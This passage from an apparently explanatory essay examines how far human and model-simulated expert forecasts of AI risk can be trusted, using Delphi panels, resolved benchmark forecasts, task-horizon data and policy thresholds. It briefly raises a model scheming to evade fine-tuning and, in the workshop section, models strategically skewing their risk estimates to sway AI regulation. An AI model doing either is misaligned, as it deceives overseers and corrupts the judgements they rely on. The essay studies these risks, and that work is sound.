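| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |

Different models gained about 4% from discussion, while copies of the same model gained nothing. Only the gain for different models with shared information was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for running four tests. The contrast between different models and copies is more convincing, because with shared information their changes differ by 0.04, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two changes are independent.

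The groups of different models were also more accurate than the groups of copies before any discussion. Their advantage was 0.042 with divided information and 0.024 with shared information, at least as large as the gain from discussion. With a fixed budget, it therefore probably makes sense to spend first on a more varied panel.

The experiment can't show whether models pool facts well, because models that received all the background information were not significantly more accurate on their own than models that received none. The gain must have come mainly from something other than the information, perhaps from reading a different line of reasoning. Three copies of the same model have less new reasoning to offer each other, and a mistake that all three make may look more convincing when the other two repeat it.

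### A Delphi panel for safety cases

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built an entire Delphi panel from one small model, GPT-4o-mini. They wanted probabilities for the individual claims and doubts in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

The panel had fifty simulated experts with forty different roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. Each gave a probability, saw a summary of the group's answers and the individual responses, then answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had varied less between rounds.

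Both rules reward agreement or consistency without testing accuracy. All three sets of second answers from the four invented experts would have met the stopping rule, including the set in which the others followed D to 70%. The weighting would favour a panellist who ignored every argument over one who changed her mind for a good reason.

The initial spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers set it high to encourage diverse views. They found that the highest setting they tried gave useless answers and the lowest gave answers that were too similar. Results changed little across a range of settings in between. Neither a higher temperature nor a role such as "economist" can give a model facts it never learned, though a role can change which facts it uses.

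On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Its probabilities were less extreme, which can improve calibration without making a forecaster better at telling which events will happen. There was also weak evidence that the panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed more (p = 0.053), so disagreement may be somewhat useful as a warning of error.

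Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel to judge eight doubts about a safety case for cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, a form of additional training. The researchers ran the whole process ten times, and the standard deviation for each doubt was only four to seven percentage points.

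That is a good measure of the panel's occasion noise, but it doesn't show whether 70% is right. Some of the doubts are hard to score. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if even one such attack is possible, so a panellist could reasonably answer nearly 100%. A simple check would be to ask separate runs for the probability that each doubt is unfounded. If a doubt and its opposite both received about 70%, the 70% would reflect a tendency to agree with plausible statements.

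Small errors matter in this application because they compound across components. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of the safety case with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a shared bias raised every component from a true 98% to 99.3%, the true overall figure would be about 87%, and repeating the process ten times wouldn't reveal the bias.

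### Asking AI about the risks of AI

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (September 2026) reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. They wanted to know whether simulated experts could help, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and those who do have little time. They found it promising that some models' risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. As with retests, however, highly correlated estimates can still differ greatly in level.

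The workshop report raises several reservations about using models as panellists. Models' estimates reflect their training data, which may contain biases or material that someone planted to influence them. For catastrophic risks, there are no outcomes to check the estimates against, and human experts disagree too much to provide a reliable standard. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept an estimate from a model than from a person, even where models forecast equally well.

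A further problem, specific to AI risk, is that the models giving the estimates are built in much the same way as the systems they assess. Jackson and colleagues describe this as circular. A capable model might recognise that its answer will affect how people regulate AI and adjust it accordingly. If several models did so in the same direction, a varied panel would not protect against it. Even without any such strategy, current models could share a blind spot that makes them overlook the same danger in themselves and in other systems.

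Jackson and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, more testing and combining models with human judgement, rather than giving up simulated experts. If the human experts on a mixed panel see a model's estimate before giving their own, the model's error can spread to all of them, and their agreement with it will look like confirmation. Organisers can avoid this by collecting the human experts' private estimates first, then showing them the model's reasoning before the second round.

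## What outcomes can and cannot show about bias

Researchers can measure a panel's bias directly only after its questions resolve, meaning that events have settled the answers. The first sizeable batches of resolved AI forecasts arrived in 2025 and 2026. They concern benchmarks, revenue and scientific milestones, and hardly any concern harm.

### Four results from the XPT

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later happened.

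| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but a calibrated forecaster will sometimes give low figures too. If each percentage is the chance the forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The experts' four figures multiply to 0.002, and four independent figures from a calibrated forecaster would have a product that small about 13% of the time. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.00003, which would happen less than 1%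 of the time. Chance could therefore explain the experts' record, but it is a poor explanation for the superforecasters'.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating new technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

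Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Metaculus found that its forecasts on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines, so the result may depend on which questions the organisers choose.

### One year of progress, scored

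AI Digest's survey asked only about 2025, so nearly all of its questions could resolve within about a year. Its respondents were unusual in that half expected HLMI by 2030 and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
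| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
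| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so they show no consistent direction of error. Respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The revenue miss was partly due to an outdated starting point in the survey question. The question gave $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by December the combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That closes about half of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, measured as a ratio. More respondents would not have reduced this error, because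 they would all have seen the same outdated number.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. These are the resolved forecasts closest to catastrophic risk, but they concern what models can do, not whether anyone will be harmed.

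### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

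The proof alone does not resolve LEAP's question. According to Murphy and colleagues, the Clay Institute must credibly report either that AI has found a solution or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and probably could not have existed without the AI. The panel's decision should be fairly easy, because Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

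Many experts with low forecasts thought the earlier dates were ruled out because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. But the question requires only a report of a solution, not an award. Some of the low forecasts for 2027 may therefore reflect how experts read the rules rather than a low opinion of AI.

Resolution terms matter just as much for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Because Alpöge guided the work, his proof could count as a "yes" for LEAP without resolving the Metaculus question.

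If LEAP's question resolves as "yes" by the end of 2027, the median expert's Brier scores for the three dates will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. All three scores would come from one proof, so they would not be three separate results.

A single proof does not refute a forecast of 10%, since one in ten events given that probability should happen. Suppose someone thinks it equally plausible that events the panel puts at 10% happen 10% of the time or 30% of the time. The proof is three times as likely under the 30% view, so it should raise that person's probability for that view from 50% to 75%, which is meaningful evidence of bias but far from conclusive.

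### Task lengths, and an outcome that is itself noisy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve of each model's success rate against that time. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 80%.

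Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

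Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the news report on that update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, which is always longer than the 80% horizon, but METR finds that the two follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would have reached about 11 hours by late November. That is three times the experts' forecast for the end of the year, and longer than the eight hours that their median forecast put in 2030.

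The size of such a miss is uncertain because METR's measurements contain noise of their own. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the measurement error averages zero and is unrelated to the forecasts, then

average squared miss = average squared miss from the true value + variance of the measurement error.

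Noisy measurements therefore make every forecaster look worse than they are.

Equal ratios of task length may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who measures forecast errors in doublings of task length will score a tenfold error the same in either range.

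### Twenty questions and one surprise

The outcomes in all these surveys depend heavily on how fast AI improves in general. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster expects a strong correlation between AI progress and the spread of self-driving cars.

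Suppose a panel gives each of twenty milestones a 30% chance of happening. The panel thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be fast, in which case each milestone has a 75% chance. Otherwise progress will be slow, and each has a 15% chance. The weighted average is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15%, or 30%. Suppose also that the milestones are independent once the pace is fixed, and that fifteen of the twenty happen.

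| | If the twenty were independent | With the shared pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of milestones | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Chance of fifteen or more | 1 in 23,000 | 15% |

The panel may have been perfectly calibrated, since it expected a year like this about one time in seven. An analyst who treats the questions as independent will instead conclude that the panel is badly biased.

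If any two outcomes have a correlation ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones for judging the average. Here ρ is 0.32, so twenty questions are worth 2.8, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.1. The formula is the same as for experts who share errors, with questions in place of people.

Suppose the evidence justified a 50% chance of fast progress, so the right answer to every question was 45%. Fifteen successes are twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the panel's view, because fast progress is twice as likely. If the twenty outcomes were independent, the same result would favour 45% over 30% by a factor of about 130. Two hundred more milestones from the same year would leave the true factor at 2, because they could only confirm that progress was fast.

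Asking a panel ten questions in each of five years would test it for bias better than asking fifty in one year, because each year can bring new surprises. This assumes that one year of fast AI progress doesn't guarantee another. Questions on unrelated matters, such as court rulings on AI, would also help.

### From faster progress to catastrophe

It is tempting to reason that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, so their extinction forecasts are probably too low as well. Part of that inference holds. If a catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats professionals at nearly all non-physical work, then

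P(catastrophe) = P(AGI in time) × P(catastrophe, given AGI).

Someone who underestimates AI progress gives too low a probability that AGI will arrive, which is one factor in the probability of catastrophe. Over long horizons, the effect of this error is limited. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Raising this to 100% would multiply the probability of catastrophe by 1.25, so the XPT experts' 3% would become at most 3.75%. An earlier arrival also leaves more years in which a catastrophe could happen. If AGI comes in 2030 instead of 2050, 70 years remain in the century instead of 50, which raises the probability by another 40% if the annual risk is small and constant. Together, the two corrections raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.7%, still far below the experts' 3%.

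The correction could be much larger for near dates. LEAP's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that is too low, correcting it could make the forecast probability of catastrophe by then up to five times higher.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about the second factor, which benchmark results barely test. Faster progress might raise it, because governments and companies would have less time to prepare, but it might fall if very capable systems arrive and behave well.

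The XPT data do not connect the two kinds of forecast either. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had correlations close to zero with their estimates of long-term risks. This is limited evidence against a link, because most of the questions were not about AI and a short record measures skill poorly. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the risk estimates one of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.4 would produce an observed correlation of 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.2.

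### Checks that need no outcome

Coherence checks compare a person's or panel's answers with one another. Suppose a panel gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. The catastrophe could happen in only two ways, which exclude each other, and the panel gives these 4% and 7%. They add up to 11%, six points more than the panel gave the catastrophe itself. The right answers would add up exactly, so the errors in the three answers together account for the six points, and at least one answer is off by two points or more. But a panel can pass every such check and still be wrong. If it gave the catastrophe 50% and each way 25%, its answers would be coherent even if the real risk were one in a million.

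A second approach is to find near-term events that bear on the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" group 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned group gives such an indicator a 40% chance of appearing. They will raise their estimate from 20% to 26% if it appears and lower it to 16% if it doesn't. (For a Bayesian, the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must be 20%.) The sceptics give the indicator a 10% chance and would raise their estimate to 0.6% if it appeared. If it does appear, it will have surprised the sceptics more, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates will fall from 167 to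 43. But the outcome tests only the 40% and 10% forecasts, not whether 26% or 0.6% is the right estimate once the indicator has appeared.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't use outcomes. It rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The XPT used it for questions that would resolve too late to score. In the simplest version, organisers divide forecasters into two groups and score each person by the distance between her answer and the other group's median. If she can't communicate with the other group and expects them to work hard on the question, her best guess at their median may be her own careful estimate. Researchers tested the method on forecasts of the effects of COVID policies and found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring.

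The method can reward effort and so reduce noise, but it does not correct a bias that everyone shares. If the right answer is 1% and both groups believe 5%, everyone who says 5% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who has worked out that the answer is 1%, and knows what the others think, still scores best by saying 5%. Published results make this worse, because forecasters can now use the XPT's medians as an obvious guess at what the next group will say. Future forecasts could then agree more closely even if no one has learned anything more about the question.

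### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They say that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways.

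One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Another is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable model exists for technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that XPT participants gave, they found mostly the same speculation that anyone might offer.

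A good track record could in principle make up for a missing explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show why it doesn't here. Both forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

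That conclusion is too strong. Their F and G forecast different events, so luck with ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 are enough to tell them apart under the Brier score, and only the 800 or so with a true probability below 1% affect the comparison. A gross overestimate would show up with even fewer events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If her 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening.

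The main obstacle is finding several hundred independent events similar enough to extinction by AI that skill at predicting them would carry over to predicting it. The argument from track records therefore depends on the argument from missing past cases, which is much harder to answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

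Another reader saw a problem with the question itself, because an expert's answer of 5% depends on how she thinks people will respond to the danger. With climate change, one can describe a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. But companies want their AI systems to be controllable anyway, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI. Two experts could agree about the technology and still give different numbers because they assume different precautions.

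The essay accepts forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Narayanan also co-authored the first LEAP report.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would still ask experts for numbers, but for more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so Belief in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If we went only by the sides we have seen, we might put the probability at 1/3.

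To judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 100% minus N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, and a policymaker would probably want to know which.

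The second answer is also far more sensitive to noise. If the expert's 0.1% becomes 0.2% on another day, the implied probability rises from 25% to 40%. The same 0.1-percentage-point change hardly affects the first answer. Two experts who both say 25% could therefore have very different occasion noise, and asking Lohn's extra questions might reveal this difference in advance.

Combining experts' judgements is harder. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the combined figure depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst treats conflict between the two judgements.

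| Meaning of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | None arises | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Discard it and rescale | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Count it as ignorance | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. They are also harder to check than probabilities. Outcomes over many questions can show that a panel's probabilities are too high, but an expert who claims almost complete ignorance every time says very little that an outcome could contradict. Lohn proposes the change to make communication clearer, not to improve accuracy, and he recommends that policymakers also keep asking for the probability.

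### Decisions without a reliable number

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide anyway, and that every decision implies a view of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs c and would remove a fraction r of a risk p of losing L. On average it pays for itself if

p > c/(rL).

A government that rejects the precaution because it costs too much is acting as if p is below that threshold, whether or not anyone has written down a number.

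Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that the government values at $100 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.02%. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are well above this threshold, so even a tenfold upward bias in either figure would not change the decision. But changing the response format revealed a larger bias among college graduates, whose estimate for extinction by AI fell to one in 30 million, far below the threshold. A bias that large in the superforecasters' or experts' figures would change the decision.

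Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of calculation because a large enough L can justify almost anything. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This rule is workable for cheap measures with other benefits, but it excludes any precaution whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, which amounts to setting p at zero.

Their objection is stronger when the precaution is expensive. If it costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 2%, which lies between the two groups' medians. The decision then depends on which group is biased, and the questions that have resolved so far cannot show which one is.
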